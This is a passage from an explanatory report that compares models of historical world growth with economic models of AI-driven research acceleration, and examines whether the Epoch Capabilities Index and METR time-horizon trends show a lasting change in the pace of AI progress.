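All three accounts describe a rise in the growth rate of world output, with no jump in its level, but they differ on how the rate rose. In Hanson's model, growth was steady under farming until industry brought a new rate. In Roodman's, growth had been speeding up for thousands of years, and the Industrial Revolution continued that acceleration.

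Roodman's graph seems to support a single curve. He measures time backwards from 2047 on a logarithmic scale, so the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before that date takes up as much space as the period from 100 to 10 years before it. On this scale, output follows nearly a straight line, and the two great revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But Hanson observes that any such graph requires an arbitrary reference date.

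Roodman tested his own model and concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, adding the intervening data each time, and actual output was above the 90th percentile in both years. Three such results in a row would be unlikely if the model were right. The model therefore describes the long acceleration well but does not fully account for the Industrial Revolution.

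Hanson's first model, a sum of four exponentials, fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola. This difference is weaker evidence for separate growth modes than it seems, because the sum has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has only two or three. The sum should therefore fit better even if growth really followed a single noisy curve.

### Garfinkel's objections to the early data

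Choosing between a break and a continuous curve depends on data from before industrialization, which are very poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines the claim, made in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and DeLong both used, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

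Garfinkel also tested whether the population growth rate rose with population before 1700. He used an equation like Roodman's, in which an exponent of 0 means steady exponential growth. The estimate ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data fit both steady growth and an acceleration nearly as strong as the one Roodman found in output. Giving longer periods more weight raised the exponent clearly above 0 for most of the record, but that result depended mainly on a single figure for 10,000 to 5,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

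A test on the full record, including the industrial period, can show that growth sped up, but not whether it did so once or continuously. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same test would still give a positive exponent.

Garfinkel leans slightly towards a one-time transition, which is how economic historians generally describe the Industrial Revolution. It began in Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, apparently made little technological progress in the same period. Modern countries of similar size also grow at very different rates, as North and South Korea have, which suggests that institutions and other barriers can hold growth down until they are removed. In several regions, counts of dated archaeological remains suggest that population surged within a few thousand years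 and then levelled off or fell.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepts that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable, but he points out that discarding them removes evidence from both sides. He also argues that growth must have sped up at some point before industry. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, and nobody thinks it grew nearly that much. The argument is sensitive to the figure for AD 1, however. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which Christiano finds much more plausible.

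Roodman replies that Garfinkel often tests an exponent of exactly 1, even though any exponent above 0 produces accelerating growth that would eventually reach infinity. Garfinkel accepts this criticism. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth has accelerated in episodes, but he doesn't think this makes the future much safer to predict, because Hanson's model also has episodes and still leads to an economy that doubles within weeks.

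The historian Anton Howes adds that no single innovation raises growth permanently. When tractors replace ploughs, the first few hundred farmers gain a great deal and later ones gain less, until every farm has a tractor and the gains stop. Lower tariffs and most other improvements work the same way. Long-run growth that looks exponential is a series of these one-time gains, and it speeds up when they come closer together. On this view, the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate because useful innovations kept arriving.

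### The end of acceleration around 1960

Growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. The fastest doubling in Christiano's list ended in 1975, and AI Impacts reports that the acceleration had slowed during the century and then reversed. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* notes that world output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later. He argues that three doublings had always brought faster growth before, so the growth rate may already have peaked.

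Both formal models would have overestimated recent growth. If the random shocks are left out of Roodman's model, a curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. In Hanson's preferred model, farming and industry are equally large in 2020, so the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs, or about 5.5%. The actual world economy doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

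Falling population growth is one explanation. If more people produce more ideas, and a richer world supports more people, growth speeds up as long as extra output leads to a larger population. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. AI Impacts is unsure whether growth historically depended on the size of the economy or of the population. If it depended on population, AI Impacts considers a profound slowdown likely, since people would need to have children at a radically different rate for output to double much faster than every 10 to 20 years. But AI that could replace human labour might remove this limit.

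Population growth can't fully explain economic growth. Roodman reports that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and thinks nobody can yet tell whether the present slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so.

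Christiano says that extrapolating forty years of slowing growth is no less speculative than extrapolating the older acceleration. He has since said that decades of stagnation should make further stagnation seem more likely. The stagnation is evidence against assuming that growth must keep accelerating, but growth stayed fast by historical standards. Even after the slowdown, output doubled in about two decades, whereas before 1700 it had taken centuries.

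### Doublings without a slower one first

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff can also classify past accelerations. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled in n years without first having doubled within 4n years.

Kokotajlo found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period. The second case is less certain because the records are sparse. He estimated that at the growth rate just before that period, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

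Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, though it had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before. This case narrowly fails to qualify, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. In Christiano's series, the largest change from one doubling time to the next was from 600 years to 200. By his test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff and the transition to farming may have been a fast one. Hanson's model also shows a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both results rely heavily on DeLong's estimates, and for the earliest periods a single wrong population figure could create or remove a break in the growth rate.

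### How common and how durable

Sharp rate changes in technology are common enough that forecasters should allow for them, but AI Impacts' figure of 15 in 38 trends probably overstates how common they are because of how it chose the trends. Some of the trends also cover centuries, so the figure doesn't give the chance of a rate change in AI in a particular year.

How often growth in world output has accelerated depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings. Over ten thousand years there may have been only two large accelerations, yet in Christiano's list, six of the eight doublings after the first were shorter than the one before. If the chance of acceleration depends on how much the economy has grown, a quantity that doubles every year could have as many chances to accelerate in a decade as world output had in two thousand years. Christiano favours counting by doublings. Garfinkel's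 doubts about the early data apply to this approach, but the doubling time fell from 200 years to 15 after 1570, when the evidence is better.

The rate changes in narrow technologies mostly ended within decades, while the rise in world growth has lasted much longer. In Roodman's series, world output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, doubling every 30 years on average. Hanson suggests that the difference arises because many processes grow faster than the economy, but nearly all slow down once the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total output begins to grow at that process's pace.

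Such a process may be visible long before it matters. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Output eventually grew at a similar pace, so Hanson tentatively suspects that organised science was the source of the faster growth. But the number of journals could just as easily have levelled off after 1750, as the height of the pyramids did.

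## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Organised science has never grown faster than people could train and pay scientists. AI research may be different, because each improvement in AI could enlarge the workforce looking for the next one. Growth would keep accelerating if that workforce grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, where A is the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, R is research effort and c is a constant:

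growth rate of A = c·R^λ/A^β.

The exponent λ describes how much adding research effort speeds up progress. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents equal 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the effort to keep growing at the same rate.

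The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. It gives the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ − β is the p of the earlier feedback equation. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

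Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling needs.

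| Doubling | AI researchers | Fading: papers | Fading: months | Steady: papers | Steady: months | Accelerating: papers | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three cases. In the fading case, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, which more than cancels the doubling of the workforce, so r is about 0.6. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, so r is about 1.7. The doublings in this case take eight months in total, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency.

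The three cases diverge mainly after the first few doublings. The first three doublings take 9.5 months in the fading case, 6 in the steady case and 4.6 in the accelerating case. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 19 years, 20 months and 7.5 months respectively.

The example assumes that λ equals 1. The value of λ affects how sharply growth accelerates, but r determines whether it accelerates at all. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.7, growth would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 13% less time than the last instead of 25% less, and the formula would reach infinity after 15 months.

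The next table suggests that r = 1 is not the line between a takeoff and no takeoff. It uses λ = 1 and a first doubling time of one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 8 times as efficient | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 7 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.2 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 3.2 months | 14 months |
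| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 2.8 months | 7.7 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.0 months | 2.7 months |

The thousandfold increase takes about a year when r is 0.9 and about eight months when r is 1.1, even though growth steadily slows in the first case and steadily accelerates in the second. Once AI can do all AI research, even an r of 0.7 would make software about 30 times as efficient within the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this to today's yearly growth in AI capacity from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

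### A permanent boost with a temporary effect

Growth economists distinguish level effects from growth effects. A growth effect permanently changes the growth rate, while a level effect leaves the economy on a higher path that eventually rises at the old rate. A level effect has the same lasting result as a one-time jump, though it usually arrives more gradually.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI. In this model, a permanent increase in research effort raises growth only temporarily. The extra researchers find improvements faster, so they reach the hard-to-find ones sooner. Growth then falls back until it equals r times the growth rate of research effort.

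Suppose research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, with λ and r equal to 1. At the start of the first year, AI tools permanently raise research effort to ten times what it would have been, and effort continues to triple every year from its new level.

| Year | Efficiency without the boost | Efficiency with the boost | Growth during the year | Years of progress at the old pace |
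|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 21 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 3.9 times | 1.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 261 | 3.2 times | 1.07 |
| 4 | 81 | 801 | 3.07 times | 1.02 |

In the first year, progress is nearly three times as fast as before. By the fourth year, the software is almost ten times as efficient as it would have been, but its efficiency has gone back to roughly tripling each year. Its lead settles at 2.1 years.

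The strongest theoretical reason to doubt that automating research would cause a sustained acceleration is that ideas get harder to find. In the example, progress slows for this reason alone, even though research effort never falls back to its old path and the AI tools keep working. The history of other industries supports this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others showing that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

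There is much less reason to doubt that AI would cause a lasting rise in growth if it keeps adding to research effort. Jones's model takes the number of researchers as given, but in a research feedback loop each gain in efficiency produces more researchers. A similar loop between population and ideas may have accelerated world output for thousands of years. Whether the rise lasts therefore depends largely on whether AI gives researchers a one-time boost or becomes the growing part of the research workforce.

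### More chips can sustain faster growth

A fixed stock of chips is a deliberately harsh assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI does the research and the number of chips it runs on keeps growing, progress can be permanently faster even when r is below 1.

To see why, let the number of AI researchers equal efficiency times the number of chips. In the research equation, growth settles at the rate where the increase in effort just offsets the increase in difficulty. If chips grow at rate k, efficiency then grows at

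k·r/(1 − r).

With human researchers whose numbers grow at the same rate, efficiency would grow at only k·r. The next table shows the factor by which efficiency would increase each year, once growth had settled, if either the researchers or the chips tripled yearly.

| r | Human researchers triple yearly | AI researchers, on chips that triple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
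| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 13 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 81 times |

These are lasting rises in the growth rate without an explosion. The feedback is too weak to keep accelerating progress by itself, but it amplifies the growth that new chips provide. The faster growth lasts only while the chip supply keeps growing at the same pace, and limits on power, money and construction could slow that supply's growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

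Better AI systems also earn more money, which helps their developers buy more computing power and build still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the software loop, so the two kinds together might sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. They expect the economic loops to be slower.

Davidson's 2023 model combined several of these processes. It linked the share of tasks that AI could automate to effective compute, and let automation speed up research on both chips and software while spending on AI grew. The model produced his forecast of a roughly three-year takeoff. The 2025 work on a software intelligence explosion examines how far AI could advance without new chips, because software can improve without the delay of building factories.

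### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work, by comparing past improvements in software with the number of people who produced them. The table gives central estimates that Forethought collected, mostly from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
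| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Graphics chips | about 5 |
| Computer hardware in general | about 7 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are imprecise. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The analysis also measures effort by the number of researchers in a field, although their average ability may have changed as the field grew.

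Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out important progress. AI developers improve systems after the main training, for example by giving them tools or better instructions, and new software can give AI abilities it did not have before. Allowing for both raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers also had a growing supply of computing power, which may explain some of the progress, so they then lower the estimate to a range on both sides of 1, from 0.5 to 2.

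The loop's starting speed also matters. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and suppose that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two. Training a leading AI system takes so much more computing power than running one copy that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. This number is heading for many millions as systems get larger.

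The workforce might be much smaller at first. If an AI system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Later systems would need less computing power for the same work, so research speed could rise over months instead of all at once.

### Years of progress in one year

Writers on these models often express speed as years of progress compressed into a shorter time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes decades of scientific and technological development happening in years or months, and Chan and colleagues describe years of AI progress happening in months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar measure, a multiplier for how much faster research goes with AI's help than without it.

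The unit resembles AI Impacts' years of past progress, but it measures speed instead of the size of a jump. Ten years of progress in one year is a tenfold speed-up. Under AI Impacts' method, a measurement at the end of that year would score nine years, just short of a discontinuity.

The unit also doesn't show how long the higher speed lasts, so a forecast of compressed progress is incomplete without a duration. "Nearly three years of progress in one year" accurately describes the first year of the tenfold boost in research effort, but progress was almost back to its normal speed two years later.

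### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which often involve training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A million new AI researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

Under a common economic assumption, the effect of extra labour on research depends on labour's share of research spending. If that share is a third, doubling the amount of labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of two, a 26% increase. In one estimate, researchers' salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of training AI models. Chan and colleagues think that automation could turn thousands of leading AI researchers into the equivalent of millions. With labour's share at a third, a thousandfold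 increase in labour would raise research effort only tenfold, the same increase that produced a lead of 2.1 years in the earlier example.

If experiments need as much compute as before, and better software only adds to the number of AI researchers, r must exceed 3 for the feedback loop to accelerate growth. But better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that falls as quickly as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the threshold returns to 1. The disagreement about experiments is therefore largely about how much less compute they would need.

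Forethought gives several reasons to expect that AI research could advance with much less computing power. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, far more of them could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could check each experiment for mistakes beforehand, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little training.

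The main objection is that some improvements only work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that software progress had been faster for the largest training runs than for small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either software efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect unless computing power also increases.

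Researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because they expected larger ones every year. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of the chips they had. It is hard to tell from past data whether such methods exist, because few leading developers have had to search for them.

To measure how well labour can replace experiments, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied what AI companies did when the relative prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive and suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much they would achieve with twice as much of each.

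### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose that AI could instantly do 90% of the work of a research team. The people would spend all their time on the remaining tenth, so research would go ten times as fast. Any further speed-up would require AI to take on some of that remaining tenth, because improving at the first 90% would save no more time. Raising the automated share to 99% would allow another tenfold speed-up, and raising it to 99.9% would allow another. Sustained acceleration therefore requires AI to keep taking over tasks that people still do.

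Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the software itself. If a system relies on two processes that each use half its computing power, reducing one process's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Some improvements are also limited because little inefficiency remains to remove. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency in that respect. AI that is very good at improving some parts of a system may therefore cause what they call a growth spurt, an acceleration that stops once other parts hold it back.

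An experiment by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives some support for this. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Based partly on interviews with two contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

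METR then let six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI agents found some improvements cheaply but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. The human contributors' returns fell much more slowly. This fits a level effect, in which AI finds the easy improvements and then stops. But the test covered only one task, which was already highly optimised, and newer systems may keep making progress for longer.

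AI progress might also speed up only in a narrow range of abilities. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it may take months to discover whether a new research direction was worthwhile. AI could therefore quickly get better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code while its other abilities rose at roughly their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, though a narrow system might discover a learning method that works more widely.

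Training data could be another constraint. Some researchers attribute most of the progress in AI software to better data. Filtering training text looks like a one-time gain, but developers also build practice tasks for AI systems, and AI may be able to produce many more of these.

### Training time and physical limits

Ord argues that recent economic models neglect generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI research. Leading AI systems can take months to train, and any fixed delay in the loop prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time.

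Forethought replies that better software can shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a developer could train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first training run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before it, all the runs together would take three months. Developers might also improve existing systems without retraining them. Forethought concludes that training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

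Physical limits must eventually reduce r to zero, because at some point further research would get nothing more out of the same chips. Nobody knows how far away that point is. Eth and Davidson see no reason for it to lie just above human ability, since people are only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. They also expect the first AI able to do all AI research to need far more computation for training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave much room for improvement.

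### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Several people who lead AI research consider an intelligence explosion plausible enough to plan for. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The co-authors who work at companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

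Chan and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. According to InfoCom, they also accept that a shortage of hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could stop or prevent an explosion. The author list shows that the idea is no longer confined to outsiders, but it adds little to the evidence about r, because everyone has to estimate r from much the same data.

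Cunningham and colleagues published their model in the same month and calculated that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The two papers are compatible because Chan and colleagues mainly consider full or nearly full automation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of AI that still works alongside people.

Their calculation multiplies three quantities, and growth keeps speeding itself up if the product is above 1. The first is r, which they take to be about 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable. The third is how much AI capability rises when software becomes more efficient.

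The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores from many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For AI research to keep speeding itself up, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than the previous version, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

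The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. AI had no clear benefit for the company's engineers at the start of that period, but by the end they reported that it made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate such gains and writing code faster speeds up only part of research.

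Other plausible inputs can reverse the result. Some estimates have software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, so the 9% estimate would be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But technical workers in a METR survey reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that would be a gain of 2% to 4% a point, below either threshold.

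An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.2 and the next eight multiplied it by another 3.3. The total would still be fourfold and the average 9% a point, but the second half would average 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, so the loop may have reached the threshold by now even if the average for the whole period is below it.

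In Burtsev's model, when organisations share improvements, the field as a whole can sustain an acceleration even if no single organisation could. Self-amplification can also begin before progress becomes visibly faster. Even accurate measurements at one organisation could therefore miss the start of a lasting acceleration.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

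### What is known about each parameter

The quantities that decide the outcome differ greatly in how well researchers have measured them.

| Quantity | What it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of software efficiency on AI capability | Strength of the loop | The best measured, though it may differ between small and large training runs |
| Returns to research | Whether growth speeds up or fades | Several historical estimates, mostly above 1; about 0.5 to 2 on a fixed stock of chips |
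| Effect of AI capability on research effort | Strength of the loop before full automation | Almost no direct evidence; rough calculations give 2% to 9% a point |
| How far labour can replace experiments | The returns needed for acceleration | Inconclusive |
| Generation time | The fastest possible growth | Months for large training runs today; unknown for automated research |
| Distance to physical limits | How long fast growth can last | Unknown |

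An error in r matters much more than an error in the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took two months instead of one, every time in the earlier table of returns would double. With a first doubling of one month, a thousandfold gain would take 85 years at the low end of Eth and Davidson's range for r, but a little over three months at the high end. At the low end, new chips would have to supply most of the growth.

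## Whether measured AI progress has changed its rate

If AI is already speeding up AI research, its capabilities should be growing faster than they used to, and two long-running measures suggest that they are. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen nearly twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before, and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling faster since 2023.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a lasting change in the rate of progress or the effect of a single invention, the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

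### Telling a new slope from a step

Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 8 points a year. It then either jumps by 8 points and keeps rising at the old pace, or starts rising by 16 points a year.

| Years since the change | One-time gain of 8 points | Slope doubles to 16 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 108 |
| 1 | 116 | 116 |
| 2 | 124 | 132 |
| 3 | 132 | 148 |

The two series are at the same level after one year, and the time it then takes to tell them apart depends on the noise. For recent leading models, the Epoch index has a 90% interval of about three points either side of the estimate. With that much uncertainty, the intervals for the two series would stop overlapping about 21 months after the change.

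To test for a change of slope, researchers usually fit one straight line to the whole record, then two lines with a break between them, and compare the errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more adjustable numbers, so statisticians add a penalty for each of these. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both score models this way, with lower scores being better. To find the break date, researchers try many dates and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors. They can then resample the data at random and refit the lines to see how much the result depends on a few points.

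Noise also causes false alarms. Orban tested a detector of accelerating growth on simulated data. With low noise, it caught 95% of the real accelerations and gave false alarms in 5% of the other cases. With high noise, it caught 85% and gave false alarms in 15%. At that false alarm rate, someone who checked four unrelated series, all growing steadily, would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm.

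### The break in the Epoch index

Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that set a new record on the index, which left 17 data points. It then fitted two lines that had to meet at the break.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
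| New slope as a multiple of the old | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch's headline figure of a 90% acceleration comes from this two-line fit. The two lines scored better than a single line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). They also scored better in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. This is fairly good evidence that the slope changed, but the size and date of the change are much less certain.

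Because the two lines had to meet, they could not represent a sudden jump. If the index jumped when reasoning models appeared, this method would turn part of the jump into a steeper slope and might put the break too early. That could explain why the estimated break comes five months before o1-preview.

The change may also look larger than it was because it followed an unusually slow year. In Epoch AI's later data, the record score was 126.2 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and only 126.5 in February 2024. Over the following year, the best score among models without reasoning rose to 137.6, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the faster progress.

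A change in points per year is a change in the rate of progress only if each point represents a similar proportional improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 4.5 points correspond to a doubling of software efficiency. By that estimate, the old slope was equivalent to a doubling every six and a half months and the new one to every three and a half months. But five points near 125 may not represent the same amount of progress as five points near 155.

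### A small step and a steeper slope

Before September 2024, the record on the index was 130.0, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, o1-preview scored 135.8, and o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly more. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, o1-preview's gain of 5.8 points would have taken a little over eight months. It took twelve weeks, which put o1-preview about five and a half months ahead of the earlier rate. AI Impacts' method sets a threshold of ten years. To reach it, o1-preview would have had to gain 85 points at once, while the index has risen by only about 50 points since GPT-4.

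Ordinary progress would have accounted for about 1.9 of the 5.8 points, which leaves a one-time gain of 3.9. The new slope is 7.1 points a year steeper than the old one. That difference added as much as the one-time gain in less than seven months, and about 18 points by November 2026.

Epoch recalculates the index as new models and tests appear, but always sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record would have reached 150 by November 2026 at the old slope, or 167 at the new one. The actual record was 174, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of Epoch's data. That is almost three years ahead of the old trend, but no single model was close to ten years ahead of the one before it.

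### METR's time horizons

The second measure, the 50% time horizon, compares AI systems with people. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI can work by itself. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, although it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

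METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, times them, and runs each AI system on the same tasks six times. It then fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that their growth might have sped up in 2024. The writer Dror Poleg gives METR's later doubling times.

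| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as first published | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019, with later models | 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Since 2023, with later models | 129 days | 7.1 times |

The 188-day doubling time includes the recent years of fast growth, so horizons must have doubled more slowly than that before 2023. Epoch AI looked for a break in METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

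METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones that a computer can mark. AI systems do worse on messier work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differ widely between fields. The Epoch index also relies heavily on coding and mathematics tests, so its agreement with METR's measure is weaker confirmation than if the two tested unrelated abilities.

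Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. In the original version of the data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes, with a confidence interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. At the recent pace, horizons take about 15 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. A 20% error in a horizon equals only about six weeks of recent progress, so such corrections matter less than the uncertainty from having few tasks.

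Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least reliable. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the system to fail often. If the system solves most of the longest tasks available, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and one or two extra successes can move the estimate by hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia puts the best horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours, so the measure had reached its limit by then and can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

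### Whether reasoning models gave a one-time boost

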